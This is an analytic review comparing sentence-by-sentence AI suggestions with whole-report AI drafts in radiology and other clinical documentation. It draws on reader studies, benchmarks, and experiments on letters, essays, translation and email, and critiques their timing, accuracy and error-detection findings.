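*Replace and Report* (2023) reached the opposite conclusion, that generating short sentences works better than generating the whole report at once. Its system writes short sentences about abnormalities only and inserts them into a standard normal report. It improved on earlier systems by 48% in CIDEr and 25% in BLEU-1. However, the standard report provides most of the text, and the tests used the Indiana X-rays, where a fixed normal report can already score well. Testing sentence length alone would require giving the whole-report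 system the same template.

*CopilotCAD* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes something closer to a tool that a doctor would type into. It is designed to suggest report text that a radiologist can accept with the Tab key. On kidney reports, a model that received measurements from the CT scan but no opening text had a BLEU-4 of 0.384. A model that received the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of the real report but no measurements had 0.086. This suggests that information from the image can help more than a good opening, though the kidney dataset had only 208 cases and the test used about a tenth of them.

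One of CLARA's example suggestions shows how a suggested sentence can introduce an error of commission. After an opening about kidney cysts and "tiny areas of hypoattenuation" (spots that look darker on CT), the software added that one was 2 mm wide and in the upper pole of the left kidney. The measurements in the kidney test were the volumes of the two kidneys, which can't show where a 2 mm spot is. The suggestion might be correct, but a radiologist would have to check the scan to find out.

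Van Puyvelde, Gulluk and colleagues (2026) published the most relevant of the more recent benchmarks in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models for Interactive Radiology Report Drafting*. They hid one sentence near the middle of each of 249 MIMIC-CXR reports and had an ordinary left-to-right model and a diffusion model each fill the gap. The diffusion model starts from random text and revises all of it over several steps, so it can use the words after the gap as well as those before it. A language model then judged whether each new sentence meant the same as the hidden one.

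With only the preceding text, the left-to-right model matched the hidden sentence in 27.3% of reports and the diffusion model in 15.7%. Adding the text after the gap raised the diffusion model's score to 28.5% but did not help the left-to-right model. All the text before the gap came from the real report, so earlier AI errors did not cause these low scores, and correct context was not enough to make the next sentence predictable. No condition used the models' own uncorrected text for comparison, so the prediction that correcting earlier sentences improves later ones remains untested here.

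These percentages are not error rates. The judge rejected "The pleural spaces are clear" where the radiologist had written "There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax", although the two are close in meaning. It accepted a "normal" heart shadow in place of an "unchanged" one, which could be wrong for a patient whose heart has been enlarged for years. Neither model had extra training on radiology reports, so a specialized one would probably do better. The text after the gap may also reveal the answer. In one example, the hidden sentence mentioned "minimal" vascular congestion, and the model could use a later line that mentioned "possible mild" congestion.

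Van Puyvelde and colleagues present speed as another advantage of diffusion. The diffusion model took 1.5 to 1.8 seconds to generate a full text, and the left-to-right model took 6.4 seconds. For sentence suggestions, the left-to-right model would probably be faster, because the diffusion model processes the full length every time. At its measured speed of about 25 tokens a second, the left-to-right model could write a 15-token sentence in roughly 0.6 seconds.

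### Simulated clinicians who make mistakes

In CLARA, CopilotCAD and the gap-filling test, any text from the simulated clinician comes from the real report. Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026), in *RadAgent*, came closer to simulating a clinician who is wrong. For 1,000 chest CT scans, they added a false remark to each request for a report, such as "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification" when it showed none. They then looked at the findings each system had reported correctly without the remark.

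CT-Chat, a vision-language model that writes the report in one pass, still got 58.9% of them right. RadAgent, which starts from CT-Chat's draft and checks it against the scan with a checklist and ten image-analysis tools, got 83.7% right. When a remark changed a finding, RadAgent's output mentioned the remark as a reason in 37% of cases, while CT-Chat's report never did.

If a clinician's remarks were wrong 5% of the time, CT-Chat would lose about 2% of its correct findings overall, but all of those losses would come when the clinician was mistaken and most needed the AI to disagree. RadAgent's better result suggests that checking the image separately can preserve some of that disagreement. However, both systems wrote whole reports, and the false remark was in the request, not in the report.

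Other tests use misleading text from different sources. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) added up to five invented older reports, which were normal if the current X-ray was abnormal and vice versa. These resemble outdated text in a patient's record more than a doctor's slip. *CCD* (2025) varied the clinical background in the request, such as the patient's history. *MedAutoCorrect* (2024) put errors into the reports themselves, but had a model correct them rather than continue the report.

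None of these benchmarks has a simulated clinician accept a false sentence and then request the next one. A small change to Van Puyvelde and colleagues' test would add this. Researchers could reverse a visible sentence, for example from "No pneumothorax" to "Small left pneumothorax", and count how often the model's new sentence changes from correct to incorrect.

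## Reader studies of suggestions shown while the clinician types

Few researchers have tested sentence suggestions with clinicians, and those who have mostly compared them with unaided writing. The most detailed test with images, from Munich, is *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026). Three radiologists reported 50 chest X-rays twice, once with live suggestions and once without, but never from whole-report drafts.

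### What the Munich radiologists saw

The suggestions came from RaDialog, a vision-language model that Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2023) had built to write and discuss chest X-ray reports. One part of the model converts the X-ray into numerical features, and another classifies the image to produce a short list of findings, such as edema or an enlarged heart. A language model then writes text based on the features, the list and whatever the report already contains.

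The radiologist went through these steps for each X-ray:

1. The image appeared on the left of the screen, with RaDialog's list of findings next to it. The radiologist corrected the list and accepted it.
2. The radiologist began typing the report.
3. The model predicted the next word, then the one after that, and recalculated its confidence each time. It stopped when the probability of the next word fell below 0.5.
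4. The words up to that point appeared in light gray within a second. If the model was unsure of the very first word, it proposed nothing.
5. Pressing Tab inserted the gray text, and typing on discarded it. Either way, the model made a new prediction from the updated report.

Suppose the radiologist reporting on the invented patient with the central line has typed "The tip of the". The model might assign a high probability to "central line lies in the" but then split the probability between "superior", for the superior vena cava, and "right", for the right atrium of the heart. A threshold that is working well would end the gray text there, and the radiologist would have to supply the location.

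However, a word can be probable enough to pass the threshold and still be false. After "There is no", the model may give "pneumothorax" a probability above 0.5 simply because so many reports contain that phrase. A rarer phrase about an abnormality would often fall below the threshold, so the filter probably lets through stock normal statements more easily than descriptions of disease.

Many of the suggestions were sentence fragments. Reports written with AI averaged 278 characters, and the radiologists accepted 5.6 suggestions per report. Even if they had typed nothing themselves, an accepted suggestion would have averaged about 50 characters, or roughly eight words.

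The list of findings confounds this test of sentence suggestions, because the radiologists could read the AI's main conclusions before they started typing. The list also strongly influences the text. When Pellegrini and colleagues tested RaDialog alone, its CheXbert F1 was 0.373 with only the list, 0.261 with only the image features and 0.394 with both. If the corrected list went back into the model, as the design implies, correcting one entry may have improved the report more than rejecting several gray fragments.

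### Writing time

| Radiologist | Time without AI | Time with AI | Change | Suggestions accepted | CheXbert F1 without AI | CheXbert F1 with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (board-certified, 8 years) | 72.0 s | 52.4 s | 27% faster | 68% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 2 (resident, 4 years) | 142.6 s | 126.7 s | 11% faster | 66% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 3 (resident, 3 years) | 133.9 s | 146.5 s | 9% slower | 41% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
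| Overall | 114.28 s | 105.36 s | 7.8% faster | 59% | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The overall saving of about 9 seconds was not statistically significant (p = 0.08; 95% confidence interval from 0.7% slower to 16.3% faster). Only the first radiologist's gain was significant on its own. The overall times are lower than the simple averages of the three readers' times, which fall from 116.2 to 108.5 seconds, a saving of 6.6%. The most likely explanation is that some of the third radiologist's reports are missing from the analysis, although the paper states that all three radiologists read all 50 X-rays.

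Each acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that the radiologist accepted, averaged over reports. The two radiologists who accepted about two-thirds of suggestions saved time, and the one who accepted 41% did not. Pellegrini and colleagues take this to mean that using the tool more brings larger gains. With only three radiologists, the result could just as well mean that the tool suits those whose usual phrasing resembles the model's.

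They split the reports into a longer and a shorter group, based on how long each radiologist had taken without AI. AI cut writing time by 18.34% in the longer group (p < 0.001) but added 12.74% in the shorter group (p = 0.16). They conclude that the benefit may grow with complexity.

Much of this pattern would appear even if AI saved the same percentage on every report. The study used the unaided times both to sort the reports and as the baseline, so a report that took unusually long because of a distraction would land in the longer group, and the AI version would then look fast. Suppose AI saves 7.8% on every report, writing times have a standard deviation of 40% of the mean (about the spread for the first two radiologists), and a radiologist's two times for the same X-ray have a correlation of 0.6 (a guess). A split at the median would then show the longer reports about 17% faster with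 AI and the shorter ones about 9% slower, which is close to the published result.

A second analysis in the paper, which sorted the X-rays by their findings, avoids this problem. The saving was largest, about 23%, for X-rays with a single finding and smaller for those with several, which doesn't fit the idea that harder cases benefit most.

The software's time measurement also favors the AI. It counted writing time from the first keystroke to the last, which left out the first look at the image and any final read-through. By that definition, it also left out the time spent correcting the list of findings, a step that existed only with AI. If those corrections took nine seconds per case, the average saving would disappear.

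The unaided radiologists typed everything without templates or stock phrases. Pellegrini and colleagues acknowledge that the saving could differ in a department that already uses them.

### What the study can say about errors

Pellegrini and colleagues conclude that AI did not reduce report quality. They compared each report with the original from the Boston hospital that supplied the images, but no expert counted the errors. CheXbert F1 was 0.40 without AI and 0.37 with it (p = 0.42). That p-value implies a margin of roughly 0.07 on either side of the 0.03 difference, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.10 to a small improvement.

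The score is a poor guide to the radiologists' accuracy. RaDialog alone scored about 0.39 on the full test set from the same hospital, nearly the same as the unaided radiologists on their 50 cases. Two radiologists describing the same X-ray often mention different things, which lowers the score even when neither is wrong. This is a likelier explanation for the similar scores than the model reading X-rays as well as the radiologists do. When Pellegrini and colleagues reviewed 50 of RaDialog's reports, they found that it misjudged severity, mischaracterized less common findings and sometimes put findings or devices in the wrong place.

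The paper attributes the small fall in CheXbert F1 to phrasing, on the grounds that radiologists finalized every report. That assumes radiologists catch the errors in AI text, which is the main question. The figures for each reader don't answer that question either. The third radiologist had the largest fall, from 0.45 to 0.35, but accepted the fewest suggestions. The list of findings could have misled this reader, or the fall could be due to chance.

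Three scores for shared wording did rise significantly with AI. BLEU-1, which counts single words, went from 0.25 to 0.27 (p = 0.024). RaDialog was trained on reports from the same Boston hospital, so accepting its phrases would bring a report closer to the reference in style, whether or not the report became more accurate.

Using X-rays from that hospital may also have made the suggestions better than they would be elsewhere. RaDialog's CheXbert F1 was only about 0.23 on the Indiana X-rays, which were not used to train it. The high share of normal cases in the Indiana data could explain some of that drop.

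Each radiologist read every X-ray twice, once with AI and once without. There was no formal washout (a gap long enough for readers to forget the cases), but the researchers spread the sessions over several days and had AI come first about as often as second. This balance keeps memory from favoring either condition on average. However, a radiologist who learned of a nodule from the AI could remember it when reading the same X-ray unaided, and one who had missed it alone could miss it again with AI. Both effects would make the two sets of reports more alike and hide a real difference in errors.

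An expert count of the remaining errors could have been informative even with so few cases. At the 9% error rate of the earlier worked example, about 38 errors would remain in 150 reports if readers caught 60% of them, and 19 if they caught 80%. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. At MAIRA-X's lower error rate, the counts would be 11 and 5, a gap that chance could easily produce.

In an appendix, Pellegrini and colleagues compared how much the X-ray and the text already in the report influenced the suggestions. The image clearly affected them, but so did the existing text and the general patterns the model had learned from reports. They warn that blurred or ambiguous images, such as those from portable machines in intensive care, could increase the risk of plausible text with little basis in the image. They didn't measure how often a radiologist's own mistake led to a suggestion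 that agreed with it.

### What the radiologists thought of it

After finishing all the cases, the radiologists rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They found the tool easy to use (mean 4.3) and not cumbersome (1.3), and they mostly disagreed that the suggestions contained errors (1.7). Each gave a 4 for wanting to use the tool regularly.

They also agreed that the tool made them write faster, again with a mean rating of 4.3. The third radiologist gave this a 4, although their measured writing time was 9% longer with AI. Pressing Tab may feel faster than typing even when reading and rejecting suggestions takes up the time saved. All three also commented that writing took less effort, which writing time does not measure but which may matter over a full shift.

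The low rating for errors covers only those the radiologists noticed, but it helps interpret the acceptance rates. The same radiologists rejected about four suggestions per report, probably mostly because they preferred different wording or kept typing. A 59% acceptance rate therefore doesn't mean that the other 41% of suggestions were wrong.

The feedback also included a request for full-report drafts when the model is confident. The tool would then be a hybrid that drafts whole reports for easy cases and offers suggestions for the rest. High confidence would probably be most common for reports that sound normal. Physicians sign these reports fastest, and a draft that missed a small pneumothorax would read like any other normal report.

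### Terms and template fields

An older system in a Boston emergency department made smaller suggestions than those in Munich. It used a patient's vital signs and a brief note to show triage nurses a ranked list of likely presenting problems, such as abdominal pain. *Improving documentation of presenting problems in the emergency department* (2019) covers 279,231 visits before and after the hospital introduced the list. Average keystrokes per problem fell from 11.6 to 0.6, so nurses usually picked a problem from the list without typing.

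Quality ratings also improved, with completeness rising from 3.35 to 3.66 and overall quality from 3.38 to 3.72, but precision did not differ significantly. The rise in completeness is some of the better evidence that suggestions can reduce omissions, though the hospital introduced a new standard vocabulary at the same time, which could explain part of the improvement.

*Fast, Structured Clinical Documentation via Contextual Autocomplete* (Gopinath, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to doctors' emergency notes. The tool suggested individual conditions, symptoms, lab tests and drugs, and ranked conditions partly by the patient's history. Choosing from the list also removed ambiguity, since a typed "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve).

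In the live test, one physician wrote 40 notes over two shifts. With the tool, the average term took 4.3 keystrokes instead of 11.9. The paper reports this as a 67% reduction, though its averages give 64%. Notes had about eight tagged terms each, so the tool saved at most about 63 keystrokes per note. No one checked the notes for errors.

The typical patient's past records mentioned 65 conditions, of which a doctor would document about five. A good ranking of these conditions might remind the doctor of a relevant one, but could also make it easy to copy an outdated or mistaken diagnosis into a new note.

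*MedKnowts* (Murray, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) displayed relevant test results and old notes in a side panel as the user typed. One physician co-author and four scribes (assistants who write notes for doctors) used it for 234 patients during the evaluation month. The scribes gave it an average usability score of 83.75 out of 100.

The five users in Murray and colleagues' study liked the system but accepted its autocomplete suggestions only 143 times in total. The least experienced scribe accepted 35, while the most experienced accepted four and said that familiar terms were quicker to type. In Munich, by contrast, the most experienced radiologist accepted the largest share of suggestions, so experience alone does not reliably predict who will use them. Murray and colleagues had no comparison group because legal restrictions kept them from modifying the hospital's commercial software.

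Pathology and endoscopy appear to have no comparable studies of suggestions during typing. In pathology, *End-to-end multimodal pathology foundation model with clinical dialogue* (2026) tested the PRISM2 model on a standard template for breast cancer biopsies. The model fills each field by answering a yes/no or multiple-choice question, such as whether cancer has entered the blood or lymph vessels. A pathologist could review such a report one field at a time, but the test measured only the model's answers. In endoscopy, *From Scope to Script* (Kaklamanos, Kristinsdottir and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that generates the report's findings from the images.

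### A year of suggestions in an eye clinic

The largest study of sentence suggestions took place during routine care in Freiburg, Germany. In *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026) followed 27 junior doctors who wrote 15,615 discharge letters at an eye clinic over about a year. The software suggested text for the conclusion of each letter, which gives the diagnosis, treatment and follow-up plan. It used the patient's written record rather than images. Suggestions appeared in gray and ended after one sentence, and the doctor could accept them whole or word by word.

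The doctors chose whether to use the tool. Eleven kept using it, 13 tried it and stopped, and three never switched it on. More than half of those who tried it gave up, a less favorable result than one would expect from the Munich questionnaire. The 16 who stopped or never started became the control group (17 in the abstract, which doesn't fit the total of 27).

Writing speed rose from 39.5 to 46.7 words per minute among users and from 41.8 to 44.4 in the control group. The difference in improvement was statistically significant, although the paper gives the p-value as 0.045 in the text and 0.004 in a table. At these speeds, users would write a 50-word conclusion about 12 seconds faster than before, and the control group about 4 seconds faster. The 8-second difference is close to the saving in Munich.

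Heilmeyer and colleagues caution that writing more words per minute may not have reduced the time per letter, since the letters could also have become longer. As in the Munich study, the measured time left out some of the checking, because the clock stopped whenever the doctor left the text editor, for example to look something up in the patient's record. The users had also chosen the tool and started out slightly slower, so they may have had more room to improve.

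The study has a rough measure of quality, because a senior physician reviewed every letter and sent it back if it needed changes. Extra review rounds per 100 letters fell from 36 to 26 among users and from 27 to 23 in the control group. The difference between these trends was not significant (p = 0.199), and users still needed slightly more rounds at the end. These results are mild evidence against a large increase in obvious errors, but they provide little information about rare, serious ones, since senior physicians can miss errors and may return letters over style.

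Users accepted 30.9% of suggestions on average, fully or in part, with individual rates from 0.02% to 100%. The denominator includes suggestions that doctors typed past and may never have seen, so the figure is not comparable with the 59% in Munich, where the software showed only text that passed the confidence threshold.

The same Freiburg group had earlier tested the underlying model on whole drafts of these conclusions. In *Viability of Open Large Language Models for Clinical Documentation* (Heilmeyer, Böhringer and colleagues, 2024), two senior physicians rated drafts for 102 patients, and both considered 95 usable as they were or with minor changes. Of the other seven, three repeated the same words over and over, and one was blank because the patient's appointment had not taken place. The remaining three lacked the main diagnosis, lacked part of the treatment advice or gave the wrong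 time for the next appointment.

Drafts scored much lower on a stricter test, in which a language model compared 509 drafts with the doctors' own conclusions. It judged that the diagnosis matched in 55%, the treatment in 51% and the follow-up in 43%. Some mismatches may have been harmless, but drafts rated "usable with minor changes" can evidently differ in substance from what the doctor wrote.

Freiburg had a model that could produce both whole drafts and sentence suggestions, and its senior physicians routinely reviewed every letter. It could have provided the missing comparison by randomly assigning letters to one method or the other and having reviewers count errors without knowing which method was used.

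## Experiments outside medicine that compare sentence suggestions with full drafts

Outside medicine, researchers have run trials in which the same model offered short suggestions to some writers and full drafts to others, as the Freiburg eye clinic could have done. Full drafts usually saved much more time than short suggestions. Few of these experiments checked whether the finished text was correct, and the one that came closest found that more facts were missing from texts written with sentence suggestions.

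### Replies to constituents

Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, asked 120 people to act as staff in a legislator's office. Each person answered three real letters from constituents, on topics such as health insurance and climate change. Forty people wrote without help, 40 could request sentence suggestions and 40 could request a full draft. GPT-3, a language model from before ChatGPT, wrote the suggestions and the drafts.

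The writer typed "@" to get sentence suggestions and chose from a menu of five. If the writer had highlighted a sentence in the constituent's letter, the suggestions were replies to that sentence. Otherwise, they continued the writer's own text. The writer clicked a button to get a full draft, which appeared in the editor.

| | No help | Sentence suggestions | Full draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time for three replies | 16.40 min | 15.77 min | 8.53 min |
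| Mean length of a reply | 115.8 words | 90.5 words | 88.0 words |
| Share of final text from AI | 0% | 51% | 76% |
| Grammatical errors per 100 words | 17.6 | 16.5 | 15.8 |
| Readers' helpfulness rating (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Full drafts cut the time almost in half. The 4% saving with sentence suggestions was not statistically significant, and those replies were shorter than the unaided ones. Dividing mean time by mean length gives about 3.5 seconds per word with sentence suggestions, 2.8 without help and 1.9 with full drafts, so sentence suggestions may have slowed people down per word.

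Choosing among suggestions accounted for much of the lost time, taking people in the sentence group nearly 4 of their 15.77 minutes. They opened a menu 6.6 times per letter and accepted a suggestion about half the time. The acceptance rate was 60.5% when they had highlighted a sentence to answer and 36.7% when they wanted a continuation of their own text. The tools in Munich and Freiburg showed a single suggestion in gray, which should take less time to judge than a menu of five.

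Writers who received a full draft mostly kept it. They accepted 25.8% of the drafts without edits and discarded the whole draft for only 2 of 120 letters. They were more satisfied with the help than writers who received sentence suggestions, but felt less that they had written the replies themselves.

A separate group of 1,000 people rated whether the replies were helpful and reasonable. Replies based on full drafts scored highest. GPT-3's unedited drafts scored 0.62, about the same as the replies people wrote with sentence suggestions. When a label disclosed the use of AI, the rating for edited full drafts fell from 0.69 to 0.65, a drop that could be due to chance.

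Nobody checked whether the replies were factually accurate. Readers had no way to know whether a letter misstated the legislator's position, so they could have rated a fluent but inaccurate letter highly. The grammar results are also poor evidence of accuracy. The software flagged about one error for every six words, so it evidently counted many things most readers would not call errors.

Limited context also handicapped the sentence suggestions. GPT-3 received only the last 30 tokens before the cursor when it continued a writer's text, but the constituent's whole letter when it wrote a full draft. Suggestions also stopped after 20 tokens, sometimes before making a point. Fu and colleagues consider limited context inherent to sentence suggestions. I don't think it is, since a tool can give the model the whole letter and everything written so far, and still ask for only one sentence.

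### Sentences compared with paragraphs

Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, avoided this problem. They recruited 131 people, including staff and patients, through a US university's health system. Each participant wrote three short argumentative essays, one without AI, one with next-sentence suggestions and one with next-paragraph suggestions. In both AI conditions, pressing Tab produced up to five suggestions from GPT-3, based on the essay question and all the text so far. The main difference was the maximum length of a suggestion, which was 30 tokens for sentences and 150 for paragraphs.

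This makes it a better test of suggestion length than the experiment with constituents' letters. However, the longer suggestions were not full drafts, since 150 tokens would fill less than half of the 250-word minimum.

Two raters scored the essays from 1 to 7. Compared with unaided writing, sentence suggestions lowered quality by 0.29 points and paragraph suggestions raised it by 0.18. Paragraph suggestions increased writing speed by almost a fifth, while sentence suggestions made no significant difference. On a 20-point scale, people's sense of ownership fell by 3.7 points with sentence suggestions and 5.7 with paragraph suggestions. Satisfaction fell by about 2 points with either type of suggestion.

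Dhillon and colleagues suggest that sentence suggestions interrupt writers and make their arguments more fragmented. That is plausible for an essay, but if the interruptions were a serious burden, one might expect participants to report a significantly higher workload with sentence suggestions, and they did not. A chest X-ray report has a more fixed order than an essay, so interruptions should damage its structure less.

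The benefit of paragraph suggestions depended on writing experience. Quality rose by 0.53 points among people who did not write regularly and by only 0.07 among those who did. Professional writers showed no significant benefit, but there were only about seven of them. Clinicians write reports regularly, so their gain would probably be closer to the small one seen in regular writers.

Spelling errors did not differ significantly between the three conditions, and the estimated effects of AI within each group of writers were not significant either. Dhillon and colleagues' regression does not support their statement that AI added about three errors per essay among regular and professional writers, because those figures compare these writers with occasional writers when none of them had AI.

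### Professional translators

Translation is closer to clinical reporting than letters or essays are, because a translation has to match a source and professionals write it. For *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation*, Green, Wang and colleagues (2014) recruited 32 freelance translators, half for French to English and half for English to German. A third of the text came from a European drug review, and the rest from software and news.

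The translators worked in two ways. In post-editing, they corrected a finished machine translation. In interactive translation, the software suggested the next few words and updated its proposal for the rest of the sentence as they typed.

Interactive translation was slower than post-editing for both language pairs. It took 54.6 seconds per sentence compared with 46.0 for French to English, and 63.3 compared with 51.8 for English to German. All the translators had used post-editing before, but the interactive method was new to them, and many thought they could match their post-editing speed with practice.

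Six professional raters then ranked translations of the same sentences. For French to English, the interactive versions had an estimated 53% chance of winning a comparison, against 47% for the post-edited ones, a small but significant difference. The difference for English to German was not significant, although the abstract gives the impression that post-editing lowered quality in both directions.

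Machine translation was better from French to English than from English to German. For French to English, the translations that departed most from the machine's version tended to be worse, while for English to German, more heavily edited translations tended to be better. Heavy editing can therefore mean that someone improved a bad draft or made a good one worse.

*Interactive translation prediction versus conventional post-editing* (Sanchis Trilles, Alabau and colleagues, 2014), a smaller field trial, tested both methods with nine professional translators and four reviewers. The interactive method took about the same total time as post-editing and needed fewer keystrokes, even though the translators had little training in it.

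Green and colleagues' study used smaller units of text than clinical reporting does. Post-editors received a complete translation of each sentence and saw at most five sentences per screen. Interactive translators also saw a complete machine translation in gray below each sentence. The study therefore mainly compared building a sentence phrase by phrase with correcting a finished sentence.

The translation experiment also provides little evidence about omissions of whole statements. Each source sentence had its own box, so a missing translation would have left an obvious gap, whereas an abnormality missing from an X-ray report leaves no such gap.

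### Required facts and false suggestions

A newer experiment, reported in *Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025), did check part of the content. In it, 126 people each answered nine emails on their phones, three with each of three methods. Before each email, they received a briefing with facts that should shape the reply, such as a date when they were unavailable. They could reopen the briefing at any time, but the AI model, Llama 3 8B, did not receive it.

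With the sentence-based method, people tapped a sentence in the incoming email and either typed an answer or chose a suggested one. They could then ask the AI to improve the whole reply, which they did for 76% of emails. With the full-draft method, the AI wrote a complete reply, and people could give it an instruction first. With the third method, people wrote their replies without AI.

With the sentence-based method, 23% of replies missed a key fact, compared with 18% with full drafts and 13% with unaided writing. The sentence-based rate was significantly higher than each of the other two. Each email took 2.95 minutes with the sentence-based method, 2.03 with full drafts and 3.20 without AI.

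The optional improvement step makes this a test of a hybrid, but that step probably does not explain the missing facts. Replies that went through it were slightly more likely to include the required information, though the difference was not significant.

Convenience is a more likely explanation. Suggestions appeared as soon as a participant tapped a sentence, and participants left 92% of accepted suggestions unedited. Across both AI methods, the AI wrote 83 replies without any input from the participant, and about half of those missed a key fact. The sentence-based method may also have led participants to answer the email sentence by sentence, which makes it easy to forget a fact the sender didn't ask about.

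This is the best direct evidence against the idea that sentence suggestions reduce omissions, but it is weak evidence about clinical reports. The participants already had the facts in writing and only had to include them, whereas a radiologist has to find the abnormality first. The AI also had no access to the briefing, but a reporting model has the image and would include many of the findings itself. As Zindulka and colleagues acknowledge, paid online participants had an incentive to finish quickly and faced no consequences for a poor email.

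*Beyond the Chat* (2023) tested more directly whether people accept false suggestions. Thirty-five people customized travel emails using GPT-4, which proposed edits they could accept or dismiss one at a time. The researchers told the model to make about half of its suggestions subtly false. People kept only 23.4% of the false edits out of their emails. When the software warned them about new information and offered web searches to check it, they kept out 43.5%.

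Both figures are well below the 60% and 80% catch rates in the earlier worked example. The task was harder in some ways, since people had five minutes per email and the destinations were chosen to be unfamiliar, whereas a radiologist has the image on the screen and years of training in reading it. Still, the result shows that asking for a separate decision on each edit does not by itself make people check the facts. No group received a full draft, so the result cannot show whether people would have caught more or fewer errors in one.

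### What carries over to clinical reports

The time saved with full drafts is unlikely to carry over entirely to radiology. Fu and colleagues found that people with full drafts mostly skipped planning and went straight to editing. This can save time on a letter, because many different replies would be acceptable. In radiology, the closest equivalent to planning is deciding what the image shows, which a radiologist can skip only by trusting the AI's reading. If half the time on a case goes to examining the image, a draft that halves the remaining time saves a quarter of the total.

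Sentence suggestions may work better for clinical reports than they did in these experiments. Reports contain many stock phrases, which are easier to predict than a person's opinion about climate change, and current models are much better than GPT-3 or Llama 3 8B. But better models should also improve full drafts, so it is unclear which method would gain more. So far, the small and uncertain time saving in Munich resembles the one for constituents' letters.

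Among these experiments' results, the quality ratings apply least well to clinical reports. Readers can judge whether a letter is helpful by reading it, but they can't tell from a report's text alone whether "no pneumothorax" is correct. Even the translation raters, who compared the text with a source, ranked overall quality instead of counting serious errors.

Audio description, narration that tells blind viewers what is happening in a video, is more informative because it requires people to describe what they see. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) had thirty beginners write some descriptions from scratch and edit AI drafts of others. One set of drafts came from a basic prompt and the other from a more careful process. For the easier videos, the drafts from the more careful process cut the average time from 38 minutes to 14.

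Both drafts for one cooking video left out an on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. Fourteen of the 16 people who wrote from scratch included it. Five of the eight who edited the better draft added it, but only one of the six who edited the worse draft did. The worse draft needed many more corrections, so the people editing it may have paid less attention to what was missing.

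Errors of commission also remained after editing. A draft for an origami video told viewers to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed a turn of 90 degrees, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. A clinical report with the right finding but the wrong measurement is similar, because most of the sentence is true and the error is easy to miss.

These examples suggest that full drafts can hide omissions even when the missing information is plainly visible. But the examples are selected and the groups were small, and eight participants mentioned that drafts helped them notice things they might otherwise have missed. Do and colleagues did not test sentence suggestions, so it is unknown whether those would have preserved more of the advantage of writing from scratch.

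Unlike the people in most of these experiments, clinicians have specialist training and are legally responsible for what they sign. Both should make them check more carefully, whichever method they use. That could shrink the difference between the methods, since fewer errors would go uncaught.

The participants' light workload could have the opposite effect. Fu and colleagues' participants answered three letters, and Zindulka and colleagues' answered three emails with each method. That was probably too few to form a habit of accepting AI text, as a radiologist could over a shift.

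## Reader experiments with whole-report drafts

Researchers have run more clinical experiments on whole-report drafts than on sentence suggestions, but they measured such different things that their results are hard to combine. Huang and colleagues came to this conclusion in their systematic review of September 2026, which included 101 peer-reviewed studies found by searching five databases up to May 2026. In 66 of the studies, an AI system wrote text on its own, and people or software judged it afterwards. In 20, AI edited or structured existing text. Only 15 covered supervised drafting, in which a clinician works with the AI's text while writing the report.

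Even those 15 are not all about whole-report drafts. Huang and colleagues grouped the Munich experiment, which used live suggestions, with experiments in which radiologists corrected full drafts, so the review cannot show which method leaves fewer errors.

### Why the review could not combine its studies

A meta-analysis averages the results of several studies to get a more precise answer than any of them gives alone. Huang and colleagues planned one for any outcome that at least two studies had measured in compatible ways, but no outcome qualified. One study measured how often radiologists would sign an AI report unchanged, another how often raters liked the AI report at least as much as a human one, and a third how long editing impressions took. Averaging these different quantities would be meaningless.

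Repeated ratings of the same cases added to the difficulty. In one study, four radiologists each judged reports on 2,145 X-rays, giving 8,580 ratings of each type of report. A single confusing X-ray can lead to four bad ratings, so treating all 8,580 as separate evidence would make the result look more certain than it is. Correcting for this requires knowing which ratings belong to the same X-ray, which published totals don't include.

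Huang and colleagues judged none of the 101 studies to be at low risk of bias. They rated 15 as moderate, 72 as high and 14 as serious. The handling of failed outputs was an especially common weakness, and it put all 68 retrospective or technical studies at high or serious risk of bias in that area. Dropping unusable drafts, such as the repetitive ones in Freiburg, before counting errors makes a tool look better than it is.

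The review rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for acceptance, preference, safety and workflow. This means the existing results are a poor guide to what a better study would find, not that the drafts performed badly.

### Full drafts at the start of a case

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) is a small pilot with one of the better designs. It is a preprint, a type of paper the review excluded. Three readers, one board-certified radiologist and two residents, were given 20 chest CT scans. Each reported half the scans from an AI draft and the other half from a standard template that described everything as normal. No reader reported the same scan twice, so none could benefit from remembering a case.

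The drafts only simulated the output of a real AI system. GPT-4 took the findings from the original radiologist's report and inserted them into the normal template. In half the cases, it also added one to three deliberate errors. The software highlighted every statement of an abnormality, whether or not it was true, so it would have drawn attention to a falsely reported nodule but not to an omitted one.

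Median reporting time fell 24%, from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft (p = 0.003). The effect varied between readers. One reader's mean time fell from 717 to 398 seconds. Another's rose from 947 to 1,015, although that reader's median fell slightly.

An independent radiologist then found 0.27 clinically significant errors per signed report with AI drafts and 0.38 with the template, or about 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. The difference was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, those counts are compatible with anything from about 70% fewer errors with AI drafts to 75% more, so the pilot offers little support for its conclusion that drafts maintain accuracy. If the true rates were 0.27 and 0.38, a study would need roughly 570 reports with each method to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

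Acosta and colleagues did not report how many of the seeded errors survived, so their study does not give a catch rate for drafts. Several of the researchers work part-time for the company a2z Radiology AI.

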